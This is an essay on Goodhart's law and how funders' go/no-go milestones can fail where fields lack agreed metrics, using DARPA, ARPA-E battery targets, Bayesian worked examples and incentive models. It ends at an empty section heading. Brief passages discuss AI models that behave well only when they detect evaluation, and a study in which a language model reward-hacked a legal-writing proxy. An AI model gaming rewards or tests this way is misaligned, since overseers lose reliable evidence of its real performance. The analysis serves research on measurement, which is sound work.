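# Goodhart's law and research milestones in fields without agreed metrics

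## What a go/no-go milestone assumes

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for improving it. Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, and others have since applied it to schools, hospitals, policing and science. It also applies to research funding when funders use go/no-go milestones, continuing a project only if the team reaches a stated result by a stated date. Such milestones work fairly well where researchers agree on how to measure progress, as they mostly do in battery engineering. Elsewhere, the funder has to use a proxy metric, which is something people measure because they can't measure the goal itself. The team then has a reason to improve the proxy even if doing so brings the goal no closer.

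### How a stage-gated programme runs

The usual model is DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded in 1958. DARPA pays outside companies and universities, called performers, to do its research. A programme manager, typically a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for three to five years, chooses the problem, picks the performers and decides what they have to show. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) traces how other parts of the US government copied this arrangement, including the Department of Energy, whose version, ARPA-E, dates from 2009.

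DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions that the agency puts to every proposed programme. They come from George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. The programme's manager has to state the objective without jargon, describe current practice and its limits, explain what is new in the approach, say who would care if it worked, and set out the risks, cost and duration. The eighth question is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?"

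The last question is harder than it looks, because the manager has to know what the exam will be before anybody has done the research. Jinendra Ranka, who managed DARPA programmes from 2008 to 2013, says in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* that a programme is not ready to start if it leaves any of the questions unanswered.

DARPA's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026), a current example of such a contract, calls for software that would make flight testing of new aircraft ten times faster. The main metric is the number of test points that engineers need to characterise an aircraft to a given confidence, compared with the conventional test plan that the same aircraft has already flown. The requirements tighten over 30 months. A prediction may take up to ten minutes in the first competitive phase and one second in the second, and the permitted rate of missed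 safety alarms falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A government team scores the entries, partly on flight data that the performers have not seen, and the highest scorers go on to the second phase.

A go/no-go review is a scheduled decision to continue or stop a project's funding. The Department of Energy's *Statement of Project Objectives* (2026), a template for its research awards, requires at least one milestone every quarter and a go/no-go decision every 12 to 18 months, with the technical criteria written down in advance. ARPA-E (2024) instructs its teams to discuss, at each quarterly meeting, every milestone due by that date. The National Academies note that the law requires ARPA-E's program directors to recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations.

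After a go/no-go review, DARPA's leadership may end a programme, order a change of course or add money. Ranka acknowledges that the metrics may also change as the manager learns more about the problem. Azoulay and colleagues associate these reviews mainly with two directors, Heilmeier and Tony Tether (2001–2008), while in the 1960s and the 1990s DARPA relied more on finding the right people and backing them.

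The sequence worked well for stealth aircraft. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, by Cheney and Van Atta, recounts how the agency asked aircraft makers in the mid-1970s for designs with a far smaller radar cross-section (roughly the size of the echo an aircraft returns). DARPA wanted a reduction of an order of magnitude, but most firms offered only slight ones. It paid for small studies, and by the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Lockheed won the contract for the next phase, and its prototype flew in 1977. Everyone involved already knew what a smaller radar echo was, so nobody had to invent a way to compare designs.

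### The parts of a milestone

A milestone is a stated result due by a stated date. It is written as a metric, a threshold and a test procedure, which serve an underlying goal. The Department of Energy's *Phase II Go/No Go Milestones and Technical Metrics Template*, a form for small-business research awards, separates the written parts into columns and includes a worked example. In the example, the metric is a solar module's lifetime, the threshold is more than 30 years, and the test is a standard accelerated-ageing procedure at a department-approved laboratory. The milestone is due in month nine.

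Nine months is too short to confirm directly that a module lasts 30 years. The department accepts the result because the industry trusts a short, harsh test to predict slow decay, and the form has a column for this justification. So even a good engineering milestone can rest on a proxy metric. Whether that is a problem depends on how much people know about the link between the proxy and the goal.

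A funder who writes such a milestone takes something for granted at each step:

1. With the goal, that it can describe what it wants clearly enough to recognise it on arrival.
2. With the metric, that the number improves when the goal gets nearer and mostly stays put when it does not. Psychologists call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The funder also assumes that two laboratories with the same object in front of them would report the same number.
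3. With the threshold, that someone knows how much is enough. This is not always so even at DARPA: for several of the flight-testing metrics the agency sets no threshold and simply ranks the teams against each other.
4. With the test procedure, that performance in the test carries over to use, and that whoever runs the test can be trusted with it. One sample milestone in the Department of Energy's template has the performer send five coated glass slides to a national laboratory, where three must pass.

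### Two milestones compared

In 2010 ARPA-E opened a programme on batteries for electric cars, Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation, or BEEST. The goal, according to ARPA-E's *BEEST*, was electric vehicles that would "meet or beat the price and performance of gasoline-powered cars". *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) quotes the funding call, which turned that goal into targets for a complete battery system: more than 200 watt-hours of energy per kilogram, more than 300 per litre, and a cost of $250 per kilowatt-hour or less. According to the call, a lithium-ion system then typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour.

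Those thresholds have a derivation, which the programme's manager set out in slides a year later. Danielson (2011), in *The BEEST*, starts from the driver. Drivers stop worrying about being stranded at a range of about 250 miles, and a petrol car costs about 24 cents a mile. The slides pair a 250-mile range with a 62.5 kWh battery, which works out at 0.25 kWh per mile, and their figures imply a battery weighing about 300 kg. The energy target follows:

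250 miles × 0.25 kWh per mile = 62.5 kWh, and 62,500 Wh ÷ 300 kg ≈ 208 Wh/kg

The cost target comes from a similar table. A car with a 250-mile range costs 42 cents a mile at $600 per kilowatt-hour and 27 cents at $250. The lower figure is still a little above petrol, and the two break even only at a range somewhere between 150 and 200 miles. The assumptions, such as the 300 kg figure, are debatable, but they are clear enough to challenge individually.

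Energy density is an agreed metric because independent groups in the field accept that it tracks the goal and can compute it in the same way. They weigh the battery, discharge it under stated conditions, and divide the energy it delivers by its weight. Cost is a weaker example because the cost of a battery that no factory makes yet has to be forecast. The Department of Energy, in another of its sample milestones, accepts an estimate of a solar mirror's installed cost that may be 20% too low or 15% too high. Still, engineers broadly agree on how to make such an estimate and what to include in it.

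An agreed metric does not stop anyone from announcing a flattering number and leaving out an awkward one. Envia Systems, a start-up funded by BEEST, announced in 2012 a cell that stored about 400 Wh/kg, which would have been a world record. Quartz's *The mysterious story of the battery startup* reports that the company said a US Navy test centre had validated the result by charging and discharging the cell 22 times. A car battery has to last about 1,000 cycles, which was also one of BEEST's secondary targets. General Motors signed a contract that called for about 350 Wh/kg over 1,000 cycles, then cancelled it eight months later when it could not replicate Envia's results, according to Quartz's *After a bad year, a fallen Silicon Valley startup is back*. But the shortfall was visible in units that everybody used, and a sceptical customer could run the test itself.

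Suppose a funder of AI research set the milestone "understand 80% of a model's features by month 18". A feature is, roughly, a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language, a person's name or a faulty line of code. The goal is presumably to know what a model is computing well enough to predict what it will do. That goal is sensible and about as clear as "cars that beat petrol".

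A percentage of features explained has no agreed denominator, because nobody knows how many features a model has. The count depends on the extraction method and on how many features the researcher sets it to return. The numerator is also uncertain. After looking at the text that activates a feature, one researcher may label it "legal language" and another "formal tone", and the field has no settled way to decide between them, so two honest teams could study the same model and report 80% and 15%.

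The 80% threshold is also arbitrary. Unlike the case of the 300 kg battery, no calculation starts from a safe or predictable model and works back to the share of features that must be explained. Explaining 80% would be worth very little if the remaining fifth contained whatever makes the model deceive its users, while 40% might be plenty if most features turned out to be redundant. There is also no national laboratory to carry out the test.

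Azoulay and colleagues similarly argue that the ARPA model needs quantifiable goals and trackable progress, so it may suit the US BRAIN Initiative poorly, because no one can practically measure how well scientists understand the human brain. A funder can help to create agreement on a target when the field already has a metric. Azoulay and colleagues mention an ARPA-E programme on grid storage whose cost target of $100 per kilowatt-hour became the industry's de facto benchmark. The industry already knew how to measure that cost, so ARPA-E only had to supply a threshold, which is a much smaller job than supplying the metric.

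### Fields without a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, described such fields in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, a mature science has a paradigm, a body of past achievements that its members accept and that shows them which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools argue about fundamentals. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton, when each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from the ground up. A preparadigmatic field lacks shared concepts, methods and standards of success, and the lack of shared standards causes the most difficulty for someone drafting milestones.

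Many researchers put AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, in this category. The independent researcher John Wentworth did so in 2021, in advice to newcomers. One reason is that people in the field disagree about what an aligned system would be. Some study models' internals, some train models on human judgements, some look for mathematical guarantees, and one group often does not count another's results as progress. Another reason is that they worry most about failures an ordinary test would miss, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation. Funders have used milestones anyway, among them the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in its Safeguarded AI programme.

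Not everyone accepts the label. Lee Sharkey, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), argued in 2025 that this branch of the field has a paradigm, inherited from neuroscience and earlier neural-network research, and that its difficulties look more like those of a paradigm in crisis. Jan Leike, then leading alignment work at OpenAI, argued in 2022 for ordinary iteration on existing models, which makes the field sound much like the rest of machine learning. Kuhn also later softened the contrast by granting that the early schools have paradigms of a sort.

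The dispute may matter less for funding than it seems to. Even if Sharkey is entirely right about the shared concepts, a programme manager would still have no agreed way to score the 80%. Iteration also helps only if somebody can tell whether the last round made things better.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote the paper that gave the law its name. British officials had tried to steer the economy using a statistical relationship between the stock of money, incomes and interest rates, but the relationship broke down when they relied on it. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". This can happen without anyone cheating, because banks and depositors respond to the new policy, and the old pattern described how they behaved without it.

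The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion at about the same time while working on the evaluation of social programmes. He argued that the more an institution relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was school achievement tests, which lose their value as a guide to what pupils know when scores become the aim of teaching. Campbell's version goes further than Goodhart's because, on his account, the work gets worse in addition to the funder losing a source of information.

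The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is the catchiest of the three versions but the least careful, because it allows no exceptions. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a pressure that grows with use, so both allow for a case like BEEST, where energy density became a target and remained a good measure of how much energy a battery holds.

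A milestone can also be useless without any such pressure. A milestone is gameable if a performer can pass it more easily by some means other than advancing the goal. It is arbitrary if passing or failing it is weak evidence of progress even when nobody games it.

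## When passing a milestone is evidence of progress

Passing a milestone is evidence of progress only to the extent that progress makes a pass more likely. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(pass given progress) ÷ P(pass given no progress)

"Progress" means that the project has brought the goal nearer, and for simplicity we assume it either has or hasn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the funder starts with the odds it gave to progress before the review. If the team passes, the funder multiplies those odds by P(pass given progress) ÷ P(pass given no progress), where P stands for probability. If the team fails, the multiplier is P(fail given progress) ÷ P(fail given no progress). A multiplier of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the funder has learned nothing about progress from the review.

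### A worked example

In an invented example, a funder expects 30% of its projects to make real progress, which is odds of 3 to 7. A sound test passes 80% of the teams that have made progress and 10% of the teams that haven't, so a pass multiplies the odds by 8. After a pass the odds are 24 to 7, and the funder should be about 77% confident that the team has made progress. After a fail the odds are 0.6 to 6.3, or about 9%.

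The table compares that test with a gamed test, which 60% of teams can pass without making any progress, and an arbitrary test, which half of all teams pass whether or not they have made progress.

| Test (invented numbers) | Pass rate with progress | Pass rate without | Ratio for a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% | 9% |
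| Gamed | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| Arbitrary | 50% | 50% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

In this example, gaming makes a pass poor evidence of progress, but a fail is still nearly as informative as it is on the sound test, because teams with real progress rarely fail. If the test is arbitrary, neither a pass nor a fail is good evidence.

The type of milestone also affects which projects a funder keeps. Suppose 30 out of 100 projects are good. With the sound test, the funder keeps 31 projects, 24 of them good. With the gamed test, it keeps 69, including 27 good ones and 42 that have achieved nothing. With the arbitrary test, it keeps 50 and drops half of the good projects. So a gamed milestone wastes money but loses few discoveries, while an arbitrary one wastes a lot of money and loses many discoveries.

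All this depends on the 60% figure. If every team learned the trick, so that 90% passed whether or not they had made progress, neither a pass nor a fail would be evidence about progress, and the gamed test would be as useless as the arbitrary one.

The ratio can fall below 1, in which case a pass is evidence against progress. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found something close to this in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's behaviour and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models compared scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five had some ability to tell safe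 from unsafe. A funder who set the threshold at 0.65 would pass this program and fail all five models.

The ratio also depends on which claim the funder wants to support. The psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, and *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) applies his view to AI agents. If the scoring only checks that an agent's script runs, a pass is decent evidence that the script runs but no evidence about the state in which it leaves the system. Similarly, when a team passes a narrow test, a funder can easily make the mistake of becoming more confident about the broad goal.

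To estimate these percentages, the funder would need past projects whose progress it had established by some means other than the milestone. It could then count how many of them passed. Battery engineers can do this because they eventually find out how a battery performs in a car. A preparadigmatic field may have no other means, much as the first thermometer makers had no trusted thermometer to check theirs against. The funder then has to guess the ratio, and it helps to know how metrics usually diverge from goals.

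### Four ways for a metric to lose its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the law. It models someone who cannot act on the goal G directly and so accepts anything whose metric M reaches a threshold, which fairly describes a go/no-go review.

The mildest variant, which they call regressional, requires no bad behaviour. The metric is the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high metric also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a programme scores many new training methods. True quality and noise are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. One method scores 3. Quality and noise must add up to 3, and since they have identical distributions, neither is likelier than the other to account for the score. The best estimate is half each:

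expected G = 3 × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(noise)) = 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5

That method is still the best bet if nothing else scored higher, but the funder should expect its true value to be only half its score. With noise of variance 9, the same score would imply an expected value of 0.3. A score of 6 on this noisier test would imply 0.6, while a 3 on the cleaner test implies 1.5. A funder who ranks projects by raw score when their tests differ in noise will therefore tend to pick the ones with the noisiest tests.

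Some language model benchmarks are noisier than others. *Signal and Noise* defines a benchmark's signal as its ability to separate better models from worse ones, and its noise as its sensitivity to random variation between training steps. Benchmarks with more signal relative to noise were more reliable for making decisions from small experiments. If a milestone requires a new method to beat the old one by one point on a noisy benchmark, a team can pass by measuring at a training step where the new method's score happens to be high.

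The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes a metric outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. The same problem could affect a research milestone such as the solar module's 30-year life, which the Department of Energy infers from an accelerated-ageing test. If a funder raised the requirement to 60 years, and only a module made from a wholly new material could pass, nobody would know whether that material decays outdoors as it does in the test chamber. The higher requirement would have made the test less trustworthy even if the team were entirely honest.

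In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for asking questions. The students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) provides a purer case. The researchers trained a language model on legal reasoning and rewarded surface features of its answers, such as citations, legal phrasing and length. Over about 15,000 scored answers, this proxy reward rose from -0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit. The model would easily have passed a milestone of "a score above 1 on the legal writing index". Because the researchers built the proxy from surface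 features, the experiment indicates how completely the two rewards can diverge but provides little evidence of how often they do.

A funder can avoid the causal variant of Goodhart's law by choosing among finished projects whose teams never knew the metric. Similarly, asking questions in class remains a good sign of learning as long as students get no marks for it. A milestone can't be kept from the team in this way, because it is by definition a target the team knows in advance.

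The adversarial variant adds a second party with its own aims, and performers can easily become that party because their funding depends on the review. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) examines benchmarks that score computer games written by AI agents. In one case, the score was an average over the scenes submitted for judging, and eleven subsets of those scenes scored higher than the full submission. A team could reach a milestone of "a game rated 80 or better" by choosing which scenes to leave out, without changing the game. Some of the differences may come from variation in the judge's scoring, since it scored each selection only once.

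*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't feel like what the original law was about. Both complaints seem fair, because an adversary usually works through one of the other three mechanisms, for instance by selecting results that scored well by chance, and regressional error occurs even when nobody has a stake in the score.

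For a funder, it is more useful to sort the variants of Goodhart's law by how they affect the likelihood ratio. Noise brings the pass rates of teams with and without progress closer together, so a very noisy milestone is close to arbitrary. Causal and adversarial effects mainly raise the pass rate of teams without progress, which makes a milestone gameable. The extremal variant can have either effect.

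The extent of deliberate gaming is harder to establish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks whose results leading AI laboratories publish with their estimated ability on other benchmarks. The differences were not much larger than those between random splits of the benchmarks, so there was no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the scores they report or pick them strategically. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the comparison would miss any gaming that raised both groups of scores equally. Performers may also have a stronger incentive to game milestones, since they can lose their funding over a single one, while a laboratory rarely loses its funding over one benchmark.

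### When a higher threshold stops helping

Whether demanding a higher score fixes a weak milestone depends on the tails of the distributions, that is, on how quickly very large values become rare.

In another invented example, one team's work is worth 2 and another's is worth 0. If the error in the metric is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and the threshold is 3, the better team needs an error above 1 and passes about 16% of the time. The other team needs an error above 3 and passes about 0.13% of the time, so the better team is nearly 120 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 5, both teams rarely pass, but the better team is about 4,700 times as likely to, so a pass is very strong evidence that a team's work is worth 2 rather than 0.

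Now suppose the error has a heavy tail and exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³. The ratio is then 27 at a threshold of 3, 4.6 at 5, about 2 at 10, and 1.06 at 100. A pass at 100 would raise the funder's estimate only from 30% to 31%, so passing such a hard milestone is almost no evidence of progress.

This is because extreme values are so rare under normally distributed error that a team is most likely to reach a very high score through a fair amount of both quality and luck. With heavy-tailed error, the most likely explanation for such a score is a single extreme error, and an error large enough to clear the threshold on its own is about as likely for a bad team as for a good one.

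Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this while studying how AI developers train models on imperfect reward scores. As the threshold rises without limit, the average goal value among those who pass returns to the average for everyone, as if nobody had selected at all. Their proof requires four things:

- The goal and the error are independent.
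- The goal has a finite mean.
- The error is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to something enormous, one of them alone accounts for nearly all of it.
- The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by a clear margin. If t is the threshold, the chance that the goal exceeds t, divided by the chance that the error does, must shrink to zero even after multiplication by some power of t greater than 1.

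They also proved that the expected value of the goal can grow without limit as the threshold rises. This happens if the goal is independent of the error and has a finite mean but no upper limit, and if the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

The decline can begin well before the limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modelled a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a metric that adds an error following a power law, a common long-tailed distribution. As they selected harder, the expected goal first rose, then fell sharply back towards the unselected average. They estimate that if metric and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can be counter-productive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Those figures apply to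 long-tailed errors, and when goal and error are both normally distributed, selection can go much further before the metric loses its value.

This may be less of a problem for research funders, because the goal can have a heavy tail as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when the goal and the metric's error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the metric becomes an excellent guide at the top end. One reader of *How much do you believe your results*, a forum post about noisy trials, similarly replied that if the best option lies ten standard deviations above the mean, normally distributed error will hardly affect the estimate of its quality. If a few research projects are worth vastly more than the rest, a high threshold may be a good way to find them, provided that the errors have a lighter tail than the projects' value.

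As long as goal and error are independent, a better project always has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one, so the likelihood ratio cannot drop below 1. An excessive threshold can therefore harm the funder compared with a moderate one, but not compared with choosing at random. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into Kwa and colleagues' paper, objected that ending up back where you started is hardly a catastrophe. One of the post's writers replied that independence rules out anything worse.

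Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where it fails and the expected goal falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. This can happen when the worst projects have the heaviest-tailed errors, which is plausible for a milestone because a team with nothing to show has the most reason to hunt for a large error in its favour.

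El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. The metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that did best on the metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best score on the goal was 56,539. They present this result only as suggestive.

Dependence does not always matter so much. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let goal and error depend on each other. When both are normal and the goal has the larger variance, the expected goal still rises with the threshold:

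expected G ≈ threshold × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error, and c their covariance, which measures how far the two move together. With a = 2 and b = 1, independence gives a multiplier of 0.67. A covariance of 0.5 lowers it to 0.63 and one of -0.5 raises it to 0.75, so moderate dependence changes little. In a heavy-tailed case where large errors tend to accompany poor work, however, they found that the expected goal sinks towards its minimum.

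Even light-tailed errors don't guarantee that raising the threshold will keep selecting better projects. Kwa and colleagues describe a metric that is perfectly accurate for projects more than one standard deviation from the average in either direction, but has a normal error with variance 4 for the mediocre projects in between. This metric is unbiased and less noisy overall than one with the same error for every project. But almost all the very high scores come from mediocre projects with lucky errors, so the expected quality of the winners never exceeds one standard deviation above average. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at zero. It is actually one, because the better mediocre projects need slightly less luck, but their point stands.) If the noise were the same for every project, expected quality would keep rising with the threshold.

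There is little evidence about which of these cases real milestones resemble. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are AI models that score other models' answers, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. Yet other researchers had already found that pushing such scores too high makes the answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because quality and error are not independent.

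A funder with a few dozen projects has far too little data to estimate a tail. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that, for powerful AI systems under strong optimisation, severe failure is plausibly the default. Their first claim seems to apply to research funding better than their second, because a manager who picks three teams out of twelve is not selecting very hard. The danger is greater inside a team that can automatically try 10,000 variants of a method and submit the one with the best score, because the score compared with the threshold is then likely to be one that a large error has inflated.

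### Goals that no metric can track

All of this assumes that the goal exists, even if nobody can measure it. Manheim (2018) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Goodhart and Campbell both made this assumption, and that the goal may be incoherent. The simplest example is a committee whose members want incompatible things.

Suppose three reviewers compare three AI alignment projects. One cares most about predicting what models will do and ranks them A, B, C. Another wants mathematical guarantees and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants tools that engineers can use now and ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is an example of Condorcet's paradox. No metric could match these preferences, because a metric gives each project a number, and if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than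 C's. The likelihood ratio is also ill-defined, because "given progress" has no settled meaning.

Manheim's real-world example is education. People want schools to prepare students for jobs, make them curious, turn them into informed citizens and leave them satisfied with their lives. These aims often conflict, and those who set the priorities seldom discuss them. People focus on grades and completion rates because they are available, but these correlate poorly with any of the long-term outcomes. When an organisation rewards performance on a precise metric for an incoherent goal, Manheim expects the reward to be either impossible to earn or trivially easy to earn by irrelevant means. Manheim thinks an incoherent metric is often worse than none, and that the people involved should instead debate the goal and settle for a compromise they can all accept.

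A programme manager with sole authority can avoid a circular ranking of priorities, because one person's priorities are more likely to form a consistent order. But passing a milestone is then evidence of progress towards that manager's goal, and researchers with a different goal may reasonably conclude nothing from it.

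## Why performers work to the test

A performer can work to the test without being dishonest. Suppose a team has spent two years on a method it believes in, and its go/no-go review is three months away. If the team fails, it will lose its funding, and work on the method will probably end. Even a researcher who cares only about the goal then has good reason to spend those three months on whatever the review will measure. Manheim adds that people may work around the intent of a metric without meaning to.

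Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, put this reluctance to stop into a simple model of drug development. A firm has finished one round of trials and must decide whether to pay for the next. Its shareholders should want to continue if

p × X − I ≥ A

where p is the chance that the next trial succeeds, X is the value of a success, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the drug would fetch if the firm gave up now. The managers also get a private benefit from continuing, which they add to the left-hand side. With invented values of X = 100, I = 20 and A = 5, the shareholders would want a success chance of at least 25%. If the private benefit is worth 10, the managers will go ahead at 15%.

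That benefit might come from skills that are useful only on this project, but Guedj and Scharfstein note that it can equally represent over-optimism about the drug. Managers who fear for their jobs and managers who are over-optimistic will make the same decision, so an outsider can't tell them apart by their actions.

### Effort follows the measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of this problem. An agent divides effort among several tasks, but the principal, who pays, can measure only some of them. One of the paper's examples is a scheme that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Time spent on basic skills raises the scores, while time spent on curiosity or creative thinking mostly doesn't, so teachers who respond to the scheme will shift time from those to basic skills.

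In the model, the agent earns a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more measured and unmeasured work, respectively. The ratio C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂, which comes from the agent's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. If both kinds of work are worth 1, the best bonus rate is 0.5 when the agent drops half a unit and zero when the agent drops a whole unit. The ratio is negative when doing one task makes the other easier. If each extra unit of measured work brings an extra half unit of unmeasured work, the best rate is 1.5. The best bonus rate for a milestone therefore depends heavily on whether preparing for it competes with the real research or helps it along.

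Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the principal should sometimes pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds when the project is worthless without the unmeasured work and the agent can switch effort freely between tasks, because any bonus would pull all the effort into the measured task. They mention related work by the economist George Baker, in which a performance measure gives the wrong weight to different kinds of work and the employer does best to weaken the incentive.

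A programme manager can't easily follow this advice, because a go/no-go review puts the whole budget at stake. Another of their suggestions is to split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. Azoulay found in *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* that drug companies do roughly this with clinical trials. They tend to hand data-intensive trials to contractors, who can offer strong rewards for a narrow set of easily monitored tasks. The companies are more likely to keep knowledge-intensive trials in-house, where staff have flat incentives and managers evaluate them subjectively.

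### How a higher bar can reduce useful work

Suppose a performer has one unit of effort and splits it between work on the goal, a, and work on the test, b. Goal work also raises the score, but only half as fast:

score = a + 2b

The performer does as much goal work as it can while still passing. Since a + b = 1, the score equals 2 − a, so the most goal work it can do is 2 minus the threshold. At a threshold of 1.2, it puts 0.8 of its effort into the goal and 0.2 into the test. At a threshold of 1.8, it puts 0.2 into the goal and 0.8 into the test. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 therefore increases the score the programme manager sees by half, but reduces the work on the goal by three quarters.

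This team is about as well-intentioned as a funder could hope for. A team that only wanted to pass with the least effort would reach 1.2 with 0.6 units of test work and ignore the goal. The example also excludes luck, so this effect adds to the problems that heavy-tailed errors cause at high thresholds.

Raising the threshold doesn't always have this effect. Any threshold up to 1 is harmless here, because the team can pass by working only on the goal. Above 2, no split of effort will pass, and a team that realises this may as well work on the goal until the money runs out. Between 1 and 2, the result depends on three assumptions.

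The first assumption is that test work earns more points than goal work. If the score were 2a + b, where a is goal work and b is test work, advancing the goal would be the easiest way to pass, and a threshold of 1.8 would force even a reluctant team to do at least 0.8 units of goal work. The second assumption is that total effort is fixed. A team that responded to the higher bar by working 30% harder could keep its goal work at 0.8 and still score 1.8. The third assumption is that test work never stops earning points. If it stops after 0.3 units, it can add only 0.6 to the score, and a team needs 1.2 units of goal work to reach 1.8. A very demanding milestone can therefore be better than a moderately demanding one, provided that the team can find the extra effort and the points available from test work really are limited.

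### Window dressing in staged finance

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, face much the same problem as a programme manager because they often pay in stages and can stop at each one. In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, Cornelli and Yosha (2003) showed that this option to abandon a project gives the entrepreneur a reason for "window dressing", making short-term performance look better than it is. In an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they concluded that an entrepreneur with an ordinary mixture of debt and equity will always do this.

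Their remedy is convertible debt, a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Window dressing still makes the investor less likely to close the company, but also more likely to convert, which leaves the entrepreneur with a smaller share of the profits. A research funder would probably struggle to copy this, because a team that impresses a programme manager with an inflated result gets its next grant and usually gives up nothing in return.

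Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, studies a different remedy, which is to pay founders when investors remove them. In the model, a skilled founder always produces a good interim result, and an unskilled one produces it with probability m, which depends on how much the founder manipulates. In the simplest case, where an unskilled founder who stays on earns no money,

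m = (chance of being unskilled) × (value of staying − exit payment) ÷ (cost of manipulation)

Suppose half of founders are unskilled, and both the value of staying and the cost factor are 1. With no exit payment, m is 0.5, so a good result multiplies the investor's odds that the founder is skilled by 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. An exit payment of 0.5 reduces m to 0.25, which raises the multiplier to 4. If the payment equals the full value of staying, founders gain nothing from manipulation, so a good result proves that the founder is skilled.

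Exit payments, however, use up money that investors need to get back. Laux shows that founders without much money of their own may have to accept a contract that leads them to manipulate the metrics, because no investor would fund them under one that doesn't. The problem is worse where outsiders find the metrics hard to evaluate, and Laux names AI and biotechnology as examples. The same reasoning applies when investors decide whether to fund the next stage. Laux observes that investors closed more start-ups after cloud computing made them cheaper to launch. This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that cheap experiments encouraged riskier bets.

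A research funder is in a better position than these investors because it doesn't need its money back. It could promise a year of salaries to any team that reports a failure candidly, in the spirit of Gustavo Manso's argument that rewarding exploration requires tolerance for early failure. Longer grants with fewer reviews would not necessarily reduce manipulation, since *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) finds that total manipulation over two short rounds of finance can be higher or lower than under one long round.

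### Designing a test that people can fake

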